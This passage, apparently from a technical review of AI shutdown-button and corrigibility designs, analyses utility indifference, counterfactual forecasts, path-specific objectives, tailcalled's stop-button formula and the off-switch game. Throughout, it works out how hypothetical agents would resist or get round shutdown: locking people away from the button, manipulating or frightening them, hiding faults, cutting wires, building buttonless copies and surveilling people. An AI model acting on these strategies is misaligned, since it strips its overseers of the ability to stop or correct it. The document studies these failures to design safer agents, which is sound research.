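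The agent may actively keep people away from the button, not just neglect their access to it. A commenter predicted that both subagents would want the button in a vault full of sensors, with no humans present, because humans might cut a wire or stand in front of the camera. An original calculation supports the prediction. Suppose people in the room block the camera 10% of the time. At q = 1/2, the agent expects 10 when it can see the button and 5 when it can't, or 9.5 on average, so it would give up as much as 0.5 to lock everybody out, even though nobody could then reach the button. An agent that accurately predicts a press with probability 0.02 would give up only 0.02. The more an agent values a clear view of its button, the more it will do to keep people away from it.

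The designers choose where to make the cut. Take the button on the wall whose battery the earlier agents let run down. If "pressed" means that the button is physically down, the battery comes after the cut. The agent acts as if the button might be pressed, and with a dead battery it would miss the press, so at q = 1/2 it will give up as much as 5 for a new battery. If "pressed" means that the signal has gone out, the battery comes before the cut and the agent lets it die. The same choice decides the question about copies. The commenter who raised it feared that, with the cut at the signal, the agent would make copies without the part that transmits it, because it would assume that the signal always arrives regardless. Wentworth's reply holds for a cut at the button but does not address this worry about a cut at the signal.

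This suggests moving the cut as far back towards people as possible. Carey and Everitt place it at the human's shutdown request, in a version of Taylor's scheme that they call causal indifference. The agent maximises the sum of its normal reward under do(no request) and its shutdown reward under do(request). They prove that if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, the agent obeys whenever obedience is possible. It also avoids building subagents that would ignore the request. To prove the corresponding result for utility indifference, they have to assume that the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it did earlier.

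The proof that people end up in control also assumes that the agent's indifference leaves them "vigilant", meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever, as far as they can tell, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. Carey and Everitt give an example in which this assumption fails. A person wants a shutdown half the time and, if left alone, asks for one in just those cases. The agent earns a small bonus by manipulating the person, who may then fail to ask. The agent plans as if manipulation will not affect whether the person asks, so it manipulates them to get the bonus. It stops every time the person asks, but the person's expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down.

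## Letting the belief follow the evidence and past actions

An agent that plans under do(press) and do(no press) ignores any sign that a press is coming. A commenter on Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) gave a small example. The agent sees a fair coin land, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. People press the button if the coin landed heads and don't press it if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth α if people press the button, a staple is worth β if they don't, and every other combination is worth 0.

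The best policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But do(·) cuts the arrow from the coin to the button, so the agent assigns a probability of one half to a press even after it has seen the coin. If α is larger than β, it always makes paperclips. With α = 3 and β = 1, always making paperclips earns 1.5 on average, while the best policy would earn 2.

One reader thought this was the right behaviour, because the coin matters only through the button and the designers had asked for an agent that ignores effects through the button. Replies under Taylor's post discussed another desirable property, that the agent should react to events that accompany a press without trying to influence the press. People might reach for the button several turns before they press it, or press it because lightning has struck the machine. A well-built agent would see someone reaching, conclude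 that its goal was probably wrong, and start a safe shutdown at once. Of the formal designs, only one that Taylor had mentioned did this, and it was not reflectively consistent.

### Holding the forecast fixed for one action

Armstrong set out the basis for such a design in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016). An ordinary agent estimates the probability of a button press given each action it might take. Armstrong's agent instead estimates it once, given only its background evidence, and uses that figure to compare all its actions. This is called factoring out the button.

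However, the chance of a press depends partly on what the agent is about to do, which it has not yet decided. It therefore has to assume a distribution over its own actions, separate from the choice it is making. A poor assumption can be harmful. Suppose the agent assumes that it acts at random, and people would never bother to stop a machine that did. It will then be confident that no press is coming and, as a reply under Armstrong's note pointed out, will put no resources into looking at the button, even if its real behaviour is alarming.

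The remedy proposed in the same thread is to apply the assumption only to the present action. The agent treats its past actions as evidence and averages over the actions it could take now. After each step, it replaces the average with the action it actually took.

The agent must also evaluate the two branches with do(·), because ordinary conditioning would lead it to manage the news again. Armstrong's note used conditioning, and a commenter objected to it for this reason three years later.

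The complete rule has three steps:

1. Forecast the press from all observations and past actions, plus an assumption about the present action.
2. Hold that forecast fixed while comparing the possible present actions.
3. Evaluate each action under do(press) and under do(no press), and weight the two results by the forecast.

In symbols, with e for the observations and past actions, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

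P(press | e)·E[U | do(press), a, e] + P(no press | e)·E[U | do(no press), a, e]

After heads, the forecast is 1, so a paperclip is worth 3 and a staple is worth nothing. After tails, the forecast is 0, so a staple is worth 1 and a paperclip is worth nothing. The agent now chooses paperclips after heads and staples after tails.

The agent also watches its button more closely when it has reason to. According to the thread under Armstrong's note, once the agent has done something that might lead to a press, it will look, though it may not have expected to. An original calculation with the earlier 10-and-0 payoffs illustrates both points. The agent can choose among 100 actions. People press the button 2% of the time after 99 of them, and 30% of the time after the other, a loud demolition worth 2 more than any other action. Before the agent chooses, its forecast is the average over all 100 actions,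 2.28%, and a look at the button is worth about 0.23. The agent chooses the demolition, which raises its forecast to 30% and the value of a look to 3, so it gives up 1 to look.

The agent would have refused to pay 1 for the sensor if it had needed to buy it beforehand. Under this rule, the agent considers the consequences of its past actions but not those of its current one.

### Actions that fit their own forecast

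Averaging over all possible actions is crude, because an agent that always demolishes things should not assume that it does so one time in a hundred. Taylor noted that the assumption must also cover all the agent's later actions, since a press of the off-switch next week may depend on what the agent does tomorrow. Another reader suggested assuming that the agent will do what a well-calibrated predictor expects, perhaps using a separate question-answering AI as the predictor.

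Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, had already thought of a way to make the assumption match the behaviour, and Taylor's post formalised it. The original motive was broader than shutdown. An agent rewarded by a program might rewrite the program to give more reward, and Olah wanted the agent to pursue reward while ignoring its effect on the program's code. The rule takes a distribution over actions, d, and calculates the probability of a press if the agent acts on d. The distribution d is stable if no other distribution, d′, would do better with that probability held fixed.

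The post tests the rule on a game with four actions. The last column, added here, gives the utility the agent really gets.

| Action | Do people find the button pressed? | Utility under do(press) | Utility under do(no press) | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
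| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 0 | 9 | 9 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, and given an unpressed button it would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and given a pressed button it would do better to shut down. Taylor found that the only stable choice is to mix these two actions at random. With the payoffs in the table, the agent must choose each action with probability one half, so that the button is pressed half the time and both actions seem to be worth 5.

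A stable mixture always exists, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that games have Nash equilibria. The rule works as designed here, because the agent neither presses nor destroys the button. But the agent expects a utility of 5 and always gets 0, because nobody wants it to shut down when it does, and people press the button when it makes paperclips.

In a longer game, the agent can check whether the button has been pressed before choosing what to do next. The game has ten steps, and on each the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. People press the button once there are eight paperclips. If they never press it, each paperclip is worth 1. If they do, only the steps spent shut down count, at 1 each. Taylor's post proposed an even mixture of stopping after seven paperclips and stopping after eight, for a value of 5. Taylor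 later recognized in the comments that this mixture was not stable. With the probability of a press held at one half, the agent would do better to make eight paperclips, look at the button, and then shut down if it has been pressed or make two more if it hasn't, for a value of 6.

Armstrong replied with a mixture of two plans that seems right. With probability 5/9, the agent makes paperclips until it sees a press, and with probability 4/9 it shuts down immediately. Each plan then has an apparent value of 50/9, or about 5.6, but the real average is 10/9, or about 1.1.

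The agent does value looking in this game. By this report's own calculation, looking is worth about 0.9 once the agent has made eight paperclips, because it still gives a press a probability of only 5/9 when a press is in fact certain. An agent that counted its past actions as evidence would know this and stop without looking. Taylor thought the two ideas could be combined, so that the forecast follows the evidence and the assumption about the present action matches the agent's real choice.

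### The asteroid with no stable plan

Arbital describes a simpler form of the stable-action rule, which uses ordinary conditioning and looks for a single action instead of a mixture. In the asteroid example, where the fixed-weight agent managed the news, this agent can't settle on any plan. The asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent starts by forecasting a 10% chance of a press.

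- With the forecast held at 10%, the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of a hit were 10%.
- Under that plan, the real chance of a press is 99%. With the forecast held at 99%, the agent would rather press if and only if the asteroid *misses*, which seems to cut the chance of a hit to 1%.
- Under the new plan, the real chance of a press is 1%, and the agent would again rather press if and only if the asteroid hits.

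The agent switches between the two plans indefinitely. Mixing them would stop this, if the rule scores each plan in the mixture separately. An even mixture gives a 50% chance of a press, and both plans then seem to cut the chance of a hit to 50%. This is little improvement, since the agent has still taken control of the button for a plan that does nothing about the asteroid.

Olah and Taylor's proposed rule uses do(·), which removes the benefit of tying the button to the asteroid. Arbital records a suspicion that this form would fail in another way. Because do(·) cuts the button off from its causes, the agent no longer accounts for how the button correlates with everything else, and it might assign the real world a probability at or near zero.

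Taylor confirmed part of this a little later. If the designers of the three-sided die set its constant q to match the real chance of a press, they get the do(·) form of factoring out. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* notes that the two faults it describes, bad bets and the suppression of resistance, also apply to this form.

An original calculation shows that both faults are smaller when a press is unlikely. Suppose people push the button 2% of the time, and the agent also gives a press a 2% chance. It treats the push and the press as independent, so it puts the chance that the button's position fails to match what people do at 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%. With fixed weights of one half, the agent accepted a bet on a mismatch that returned 3 for a stake of 1. It would now refuse that bet but still accept one that returned 30. If people will bomb the agent when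 a push fails, destroying normal work worth 100, it will give up as much as 2 to persuade them not to, compared with 25 in the earlier example, where people pushed half the time.

Evidence helps further, because an agent that sees a hand on the button predicts a press with near certainty and from then on cares little about worlds where the push fails. A trader who wants to exploit the agent has to make the bet before there is any evidence.

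### Paying not to see the coin

The remedy makes the agent act correctly once it has seen the coin. What follows is an original calculation of whether the agent would choose to look. Take α = 3 and β = 1 again, and suppose the coin is still under a cup. The agent assigns a probability of one half to a press. It evaluates each policy under do(press) and do(no press), and in both branches the coin is equally likely to have landed either way.

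| Policy | Real average utility | Value to the agent before it sees the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 2 | 1.0 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 0 | 1.0 |

Following the coin has a value of only 1.0 because, with the link to the button cut, the coin seems to be noise. Under do(press), the agent would make the valuable paperclip half the time, for 1.5, and under do(no press) it would make the staple half the time, for 0.5, which averages to 1.0. Before it looks, the agent therefore rates the best and worst policies in the table equally.

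The agent can also predict that if somebody lifts the cup, it will update its forecast and follow the coin, for a value of 1.0. If the cup stays down, it will make a paperclip, for 1.5. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to keep the cup down, whereas an agent with accurate beliefs would give up as much as 0.5 to lift it. The two figures are equal only because of the payoffs chosen. In general, the agent under the remedy gives up as much as (α − β)/4 to keep the cup down, while lifting it is actually worth β/2.

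Good's theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because one of the conditions Skyrms lists is that the agent expects to draw the right conclusion from what it sees, and this agent does not. By the agent's present standard, its later self makes a mistake if it sees heads and becomes certain of a press.

Taylor had raised this worry about the remedy in general terms. At an early step, the agent assigns some probability to a press and treats the press as an independent draw from it. It may therefore want to rewrite itself so that it never updates this probability, which is a failure of reflective consistency. In the coin example, it would give up as much as 0.5 to become the agent the commenter started with, which sees the coin and makes a paperclip regardless. This failure does no harm if the agent can neither rewrite itself nor avoid the evidence, but few designers could be sure of both.

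The agent objects only to evidence about why or whether people will press the button, not to looking at the button itself. We can compare the two using the 10-and-0 payoffs and assuming that people always reach for the button before they press it. In one case, the agent can wait and look at the button. In the other, it has to commit before the press and can only check whether someone is reaching for the button.

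| Forecast of a press | A look at the button | Seeing the hand, accurate beliefs | Seeing the hand, under the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.19 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

At a forecast of 0.3, for instance, continuing without seeing the hand is worth 7. If the agent sees whether a hand is there, it will stop 30% of the time and continue 70%. Since it regards the hand as unrelated to the button, it values seeing whether the hand is there at 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.8. It would therefore give up as much as 1.2 to turn the camera away from people.

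The agent will therefore give up as much utility as an accurate agent would to see its button, and will also give up utility to avoid seeing the people near it. This is an awkward result for a rule meant to make agents react when someone reaches for the button, because the agent does react if it sees this happen but would prefer not to see it.

### Steering through past actions

The agent holds its forecast of a press fixed when it chooses an action, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. But the action becomes part of the evidence for its later forecasts and can change them. The agent cares about this because its later self will act on those forecasts, and it cares what that self will do.

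In the demolition example, the agent forecasts a 2.28% chance of a press when it chooses. If it picks the demolition, its later self will forecast a 30% chance and give up 1 to look, even though looking is worth only 0.23 by the present forecast. The agent counts this as a loss of about 0.77 but accepts it because the demolition is worth 2 more than any other option. If the demolition were worth only 0.5 more, the agent would choose a quieter option.

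The agent can hide a fault for the same reason it avoids alarming actions, though only the latter sounds like good behaviour. If telling people about a fault also raises the chance of a press to 30%, the agent would give up as much as 0.77 to keep the fault secret. It does this to stop its later self from spending resources on a press that, by its present calculation, is no more likely than before, rather than to prevent a press. That motive doesn't help the people who aren't told about the fault.

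This effect can also work in people's favour. Suppose again that the button is on the wall and "pressed" means that the signal has gone out, so the agent has no direct reason to replace the battery. It forecasts a press with probability 0.3. If the battery dies, the agent's later self will correctly forecast that no signal can come, and will give up its shutdown machinery for any small gain. By the agent's present forecast, that machinery is worth 3. The agent will therefore replace the battery to keep its later self prepared, unless rewriting itself to keep the forecast at 0.3 takes less effort. People's access to the button then depends on the agent being unable to rewrite itself easily.

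The thread under Armstrong's note describes a case in which steering might build up in small steps. Suppose the agent writes a message one bit at a time and, when choosing each bit, treats a button press as independent of that bit. It chooses no bit to influence whether people press the button, but the finished message may well do so. The thread left open what such an agent would write. If the agent ignored its later forecasts of a press, it would have no reason to use the message to influence the press. If it predicted those forecasts, as in the examples above, it might prefer bits that leave the forecast unchanged.

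Armstrong's *Double indifference is better indifference* (2016) deals with a related motive in agents that receive compensation for a change of goals. The compensation depends on the agent's own estimates of what it would have earned, so an agent that expects a change can gain by altering its estimator, the part of itself that makes these estimates. It can't distort the estimates too far, because it will need them for later decisions. Armstrong adds a second layer of compensation, calculated with the present estimator, to cancel this gain. The second layer is unnecessary if the estimators are unbiased, meaning that the agent expects each later estimate to equal its present one on average.

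The remedy would still fail even if the agent's forecasts were unbiased. Before the coin toss, the agent expects its later forecast to be 1 or 0 with equal probability. These average to one half, which is its present forecast, yet the agent still wants to avoid the coin. Compensation is added to utility, so errors in opposite directions cancel, but an agent that acts on a forecast does worse when the forecast is wrong in either direction.

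### A protected variable over many steps

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended Taylor's rule to agents that make a long series of choices. The paper calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and an agent could easily do harm by trying to change it. At each step, the designers forecast how the delicate part would develop if the agent took some default action, then evaluate the agent's real options with the delicate part fixed to that forecast. The forecast starts from the current state of the world, so it includes the results of everything the agent has already done.

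Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Their agent evaluates every option as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the next evaluation starts with a clear path, and the agent takes the short way.

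The agent also uses the clear path after pushing the person in by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time, this sometimes happened, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. Conditioning on past actions means that the agent doesn't push the person in order to clear the path, but will use the path once it is clear.

The agent also cannot plan such an accident to benefit its later self. When it considers pushing, the person's position is fixed for the later steps too, so the later self in its plan still finds the path blocked. The coin is different because it is only evidence about the protected variable. do(·) leaves the coin free to vary, so the agent's later self reads it and draws a conclusion that the earlier self rejects. In the framework of Farquhar and colleagues, forecasts also depend on the unprotected parts of the world, so an agent that predicts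 its later forecasts could probably have the same conflict with itself.

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to forecast the protected variable. If that variable were a shutdown button, the choice of method would determine whether the agent watched it. The simplest method is to assume that the variable stays as it is. An agent whose button is up would then act as if nobody will ever press it, and would make no effort to check. The second is a rule of thumb for how the variable usually changes, which for a button might be the past rate of presses. The third, which they consider the most principled, is to simulate what would happen if the agent followed a trusted default policy. The predicted chance of a press could then rise when people look alarmed, but it would be wrong if the agent's real behaviour was more alarming than the default. Unlike Olah and Taylor, Farquhar and colleagues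 want the default to be independent of the policy the agent is learning, because the standard proofs that learning converges depend on this.

Their second experiment concerns a variable that the agent has no reason to change. They simulated a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, whose tastes move towards whatever they are shown. All three kinds of forecast slowed the change in tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the tastes still changed, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the protected part of the world is "stable", meaning that ordinary activity is unlikely to damage it. A shutdown button in a busy workshop may not be stable, because an agent with no motive to influence the button can still park a crane in front of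 it. Under this rule, the agent would also have no direct reason to move the crane.

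## Agents that watch whether people want to press the button

An agent whose shutdown forecast follows the evidence reacts when it sees a hand reaching for its button, but it would prefer not to see the hand, and it has no direct reason to move a crane out of the person's way. In *Stop button* (2021), the LessWrong user tailcalled proposed a utility function that avoids both faults by treating people's *wish* to press the button, rather than the button itself, as the thing the agent cannot influence.

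### Moving the cut back to the wish

The formula is short:

U = B_s + V_f

B measures whether the button goes down and the agent then shuts down within some short time, such as a minute. V is the utility function for normal work, called U_N above, and it may be badly flawed. The subscript s means the agent evaluates B in a counterfactual where somebody tries to press the button, and f means it evaluates V in a counterfactual where nobody tries.

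To calculate these, the agent needs a causal model of the world with an identifiable variable for "a human wants to press the button". It simulates the future twice, holding that variable at "yes" for B and at "no" for V, whatever the model would otherwise predict. The agent has to follow a single policy that does well in both futures, and it can learn which one it is in only from people's behaviour. tailcalled compares this to a fixed 50% uncertainty about whether the agent should stop or continue.

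*Stop buttons and causal graphs* notes that the agent ignores an approaching hand when do(·) is applied to the button itself. Here do(·) is applied to whether people want to press the button, so the hand, the door, the battery and the wires are all downstream of the intervention. If the battery in the wall button dies, people who want to press the button can no longer stop the agent, so B_s falls. This agent therefore has a direct reason to replace the battery and keep the room unlocked.

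By the same reasoning, tailcalled argues that the agent would neither block nor provoke a press. Blocking the button lowers B_s and adds almost nothing to V_f, because V_f is evaluated for the case where nobody is trying to press it. If the agent presses the button itself, it ends its normal work, which lowers V_f and barely raises B_s as long as people can press the button unaided. Calming or alarming people gains nothing, because the agent evaluates both terms as if people's wishes were already settled.

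The post scores a series of scenarios on both terms. These are some of them:

| Scenario | B_s | V_f |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works well, and nobody stops it although they could | High | High |
| People are so pleased with the agent that they destroy the button | Low | High |
| The agent persuades them to keep the button | High | High |
| The agent kills people before they can press the button | Low | High |
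| Hostile aliens want to press the button; the agent keeps them away but watches for people who want it pressed | High | High |
| The agent stops when asked, but its drones carry on and kill everyone | High | High |

This is the first design so far in which the agent argues with satisfied users to save its off-switch. The drones are a serious gap, discussed below. The agent also has no reason to tell people about its faults, because what people know affects their wishes, and their wishes come before the cut.

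### What it is worth to read people's wishes

tailcalled's list of problems begins with the prediction that the agent will go to great lengths to detect whether anyone wants to stop it. Someone who wants to press it might trip and die on the way. An agent that had detected the wish could press the button for them, and so raise B_s.

This is the value of information about which counterfactual the agent is in, and an original calculation gives its size. Suppose a prompt stop is worth 10 in the first counterfactual and a finished job is worth 10 in the second. An agent with no working button and no view of people's wishes can get 10 from one or the other, but not both. With a perfect view it gets 20, minus the value of any work it gives up to get that view. B counts only the press and the stop, so the lost work reduces only V_f. The agent would give up nearly all its normal work rather than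 act without knowing what people want.

Suppose instead that the button works, and 95% of people who want to press it succeed. Catching the other 5% is worth 0.5, so the agent would give up as much as a twentieth of its normal work to do so. An agent that accurately put the chance that someone wants to press the button at 2% would give up only about 0.01. Further improvements are worth less, but always something, so the agent makes each one if the normal work it must give up is worth less than the improvement. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% is worth 0.4, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% is worth 0.09, and the next tenfold cut is worth 0.009.

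The agent's monitoring could become invasive because the best evidence of what people want is found close to them. Though tailcalled accepted this, they didn't consider it a terrible problem. The agent also has an incentive to keep people alive, since the dead can't reveal that they want it to stop. In the worst case, tailcalled wrote, it might keep them alive in conditions worse than death.

### The training scheme and its correction

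tailcalled guessed that the agent would be a deep-learning system with two linked models, one of physical events and one of people's behaviour. To produce a counterfactual, the designers swap the model of people. They sample a scenario and run it once with people who want to press the button and once with people who do not, then adjust the policy to raise B in the first run and V in the second. The simulated people should act much as real ones would. Otherwise, a real person might have to behave in some odd, specific way before the agent let them reach the button.

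The post added that a run might begin with the original model of people and switch to a modified one partway through, so that the agent could not immediately tell which scenario it was in. In the comments, tailcalled corrected this, saying that a run should begin with people who do not want to press the button and then switch to people who do. With this correction, the agent does not affect people's wishes at any point in its training.

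### Frightening people to learn the answer early

The correction came out of a long exchange with Nate Soares, who argued that the agent had a motive to frighten people. It could alarm them on the first day to see whether they tried to press the button, and shut down if they did. Otherwise, it would know that nobody was going to stop it and could drop every precaution.

This motive could be strong. In a made-up example, people in the first counterfactual try to press the button on one of 30 days, and keeping the button accessible takes 0.1 a day from normal work. If frightening people made them try on the first day instead, the agent could skip the precautions on the other 29 days whenever nobody reacted, so it would give up as much as 2.9 of normal work to frighten them.

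The correction answers this objection because, if the simulated people's wishes follow a schedule that the agent can't affect, frightening them neither brings those wishes forward nor reveals them. tailcalled also argued that frightened people might hide their wish to press the button until they could act on it safely, whereas people with easy access to a button will press it, but conceded that some tricks might still work, such as pretending that the button was about to become inaccessible.

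Soares then found a fault in the corrected version. In effect, one coin toss set people's wishes at the start, and a second, at some unknown later time, reset them and determined whether B or V counted. An agent that expected the second toss in about a year would resist an early shutdown, because people's early wishes did not predict the later result. tailcalled responded by redefining the counterfactuals. The first now covers every course of events in which somebody tries to press the button at some point, and the second covers only those in which nobody ever does, so a single attempt determines which one applies.

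Soares eventually restated the idea as an agent certain that people's desire to stop it changes over time in a way it can't influence. Its utility is B if the desire ever crosses a threshold, and V otherwise. Soares could not break this version in 30 seconds and counted that as progress, but saw that anyone could take the agent's money by betting that people would want to stop it as soon as it acted frighteningly. tailcalled suggested a more dangerous bet, where somebody offers the agent $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable if nobody shuts it down. The agent accepts because it assumes that the unsafe act has no effect on what people want. Taylor's agent was also open to bad bets, but in tailcalled's example the agent has to carry out the unsafe act to collect the money.

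### Shielding the button from ordinary wishes

Soares's other main objection was that real wishes have causes. Suppose people want to press the button because they see the agent preparing something terrible. The formula mentions only wishes that come from an outside intervention, so the agent may conclude that this wish is no evidence about B, lock the doors and put the button behind heavy shielding.

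tailcalled replied that training would discourage this. If the policy builds a lockable lair, the simulated runs will contain lairs, and in some of them the designers will make people want to stop the agent. A locked lair then lowers B. Setting a wish to "yes" when it is already "yes" changes nothing, so the agent can't distinguish a wish with causes from one without. It could learn to lock the lair only outside the counterfactuals, but it would first have to detect that it was outside them.

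This seems right about any single moment, but Soares was concerned with patterns over time. People's wishes never depend on the agent's behaviour in training, but they do in the real world. A capable agent would notice this, conclude that the variable its utility depends on no longer exists, and perhaps keep people from the button in the meantime. The correction strengthens this objection because it removes the only parts of training in which people could have reacted to the agent.

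A month later, in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled accepted much of this. tailcalled's example is an agent that plans the food for a meetup. In each training run, people spontaneously ask for a randomly chosen dish, and the agent earns reward if they get it. At a real meetup, people object just after the agent suggests something. One such objection could be a coincidence, but a series of them shows that people are reacting to the agent's suggestions. What they say is then no longer evidence of which dish was randomly chosen, so the agent has no reason to respect it.

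Training does little to prevent this conclusion, because long runs of coincidence almost never come up. Suppose a simulated wish happens to change just after an alarming action one time in 20. Five coincidences in a row then occur once in 3.2 million tries. A policy that treats five such changes in a row as proof of a reaction loses almost nothing in training, but real people could produce five in a row in an afternoon.

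tailcalled still thought that a stop button might escape the problem. It carries a single bit, and the agent shuts down at the first sign that somebody wants it to, before it has seen much evidence. This is plausible for an agent that looks only at the button. But the formula also gives the agent a reason to study people closely, and people frown, ask questions and complain long before they try to stop a machine. The better its system for observing them, the sooner it will find out that they react to what it does.

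More realistic counterfactuals would delay the discovery, but the people in them would react to being frightened, so the agent would again have a motive to frighten them. tailcalled rejected this remedy because it would give the agent some control over when people react. Another option was to score the agent on its worst counterfactual instead of the average, but tailcalled expected the worst cases to be too extreme to be useful.

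### Discarding the button after a quiet month

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought the agent would destroy the physical button once it was confident that nobody really wanted to stop it. The 30-day example supports this. If the attempt is equally likely to fall on any day, the agent would give up as much as 10 for a working button on the first morning. After 15 quiet days, half of the possible days remain, and the button is worth 5. On the last morning it is worth 0.33. After that it is worth nothing, so the agent can dismantle it and reuse the parts.

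tailcalled agreed that this would happen if the training runs were as long as the agent's plans. With shorter runs, it is unclear how the agent should behave once it has been working for longer than a run lasts. tailcalled's other idea was to apply the formula to each action separately, instead of to the whole policy. The agent would then prepare for both counterfactuals at every step and never decide which one it was in, so it would always keep the button.

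Such an agent would also stop watching people, since it would draw no conclusion from what it saw. It would leave the door open for someone on the way to the button, but would not press the button for them if they fell. After someone pressed the button, the agent would still weigh stopping against carrying on, so the designers might need a button that cuts the power without its cooperation.

Ryan Carey (2018), in *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, had proposed a lower bound to fix a similar fault, in which a modified design that learned about the button could become overconfident about the button's state. A version of that bound, constructed here for tailcalled's agent, would never let the weight on the first counterfactual fall below 5%. The agent would then give up about 0.5 to keep its button no matter how many quiet days had passed, but it would also go on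 watching people indefinitely.

### Cutting the wires and building a second machine

Soares also suggested that the agent could disconnect the button's wires, press the button and carry on working. tailcalled pointed out that B requires the agent to shut down as a result of the press, so cutting the wires lowers B_s. In the other counterfactual, where nobody tries to press the button, cutting the wires protects normal work only from accidents.

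Whether that is enough depends on the scale of the two functions, which the formula doesn't specify. Suppose an accident presses the button once in 1,000 runs. If a stop and a finished job are each worth 10, the agent loses 0.01 on average to accidents and would lose 10 by cutting the wires, so it leaves them alone. If a finished job is instead worth a million, the agent loses 1,000 on average to accidents, so it cuts the wires. Another commenter had a similar worry about false signals, which was that when V is large, the agent may disable anything that could stop it before it is sure that somebody wants it to stop. tailcalled agreed that the designers would have to balance the two kinds of error.

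Even with the correction, the agent can satisfy both terms by building a copy of itself with no button and then shutting down on request. tailcalled called this the main flaw in the proposal, and noted that the agent could more simply arrange to be restarted after it stops. B also doesn't require the cranes to stop, so the agent fails the fourth of the original desiderata even though it preserves its own button. tailcalled suggested subtracting a third term, I_p, for the agent's impact on the world if somebody presses the button, but had not worked the idea out and saw this as a separate problem.

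### Limits on watching

The formula doesn't limit how much the agent watches people, so the designers would have to add a limit. They could do this with a penalty for each observation system the agent builds. If the penalty were 0.1 in the earlier example, the agent would build the first system, worth 0.4, but not the second, worth 0.09. One wish in a hundred would then go unmet. The penalty would have to depend on how intrusive a system is, not just on how much power it uses, because a hidden camera uses very little. The penalty might also lead the agent to make people easier to read instead, for instance by keeping them next to the button.

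A satisficing goal would let the agent stop improving once, say, 99% of wishes led to a shutdown, but it would give up on the remaining 1%. tailcalled blamed the excessive watching on maximisation in general, and thought that deep learning might settle for "good enough" unless pushed very hard. The threshold has to apply to B. If only V were capped, the agent would watch people more closely, because it would have no other use for its spare resources once normal work reached the cap. Even with a threshold on B, a satisficer may accept a modest plan but could still choose an elaborate one.

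The designers could also reduce the number of people the agent watches. Read literally, the formula covers everyone on Earth, and tailcalled noted that an agent that any one person could stop would need everyone's consent to operate. If the designers counted only a named operator, the agent would not have to watch anyone else, but nobody else could stop it. If they counted only people nearby, they would have to decide what the agent should do when nobody is near.

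## Agents that learn from the press what people want

tailcalled's agent acts as if people's wish to stop it came from outside, so it ignores their reasons. Another kind of agent values the switch because of those reasons. It tries to do what is good for people without knowing exactly what that is, and it treats a press as evidence that it was about to do harm. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this idea as a game between one person and one robot.

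### Acting, switching off or waiting

The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

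The robot and the person receive the same payoff. A rational person stops the robot only when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person's answer, the best the robot can expect is max(E[U], 0), which it gets by acting if the action looks good on average and switching off if it doesn't. The switch is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is a value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive or negative. As in Good's theorem, the value is never below zero, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good.

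In an original example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting gives 6 on average, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot would therefore give up as much as 4, the difference between the two, to keep the switch.

More generally, if the action has probability p of being bad and the stakes are still +10 and −10, the switch is worth 10·min(p, 1 − p). The same formula gave the value that an agent with accurate beliefs about a press placed on a perfect look at its button, but p was the chance of a press in that earlier case.

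### What people want and whether they will press

The robot in the example predicts a press with probability 0.4 and acts on that prediction, but the switch is valuable to it because the person's press carries information about U. If lightning set off the switch instead, with the same probability whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Acting at once would be worth 2, so the robot would give up as much as 0.8 to disable the switch.

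Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that if the robot models the person's presses as random and unrelated to U, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. They compare this result to the indifference that Soares and colleagues obtained.

The belief about what people want also gives the agent a reason to maintain people's side of the switch. In the example of the button on the wall, if the robot goes ahead when it hears nothing, a dead battery makes waiting worth only 2, the same as acting at once. The robot would therefore give up as much as 4 for a new battery. The earlier agent, with accurate beliefs and a free look, let the battery run down. This robot has a reason to replace it, because a bad action is still bad when nobody can object to it. For the same reason, the robot wants the door to the room unlocked and the person awake.

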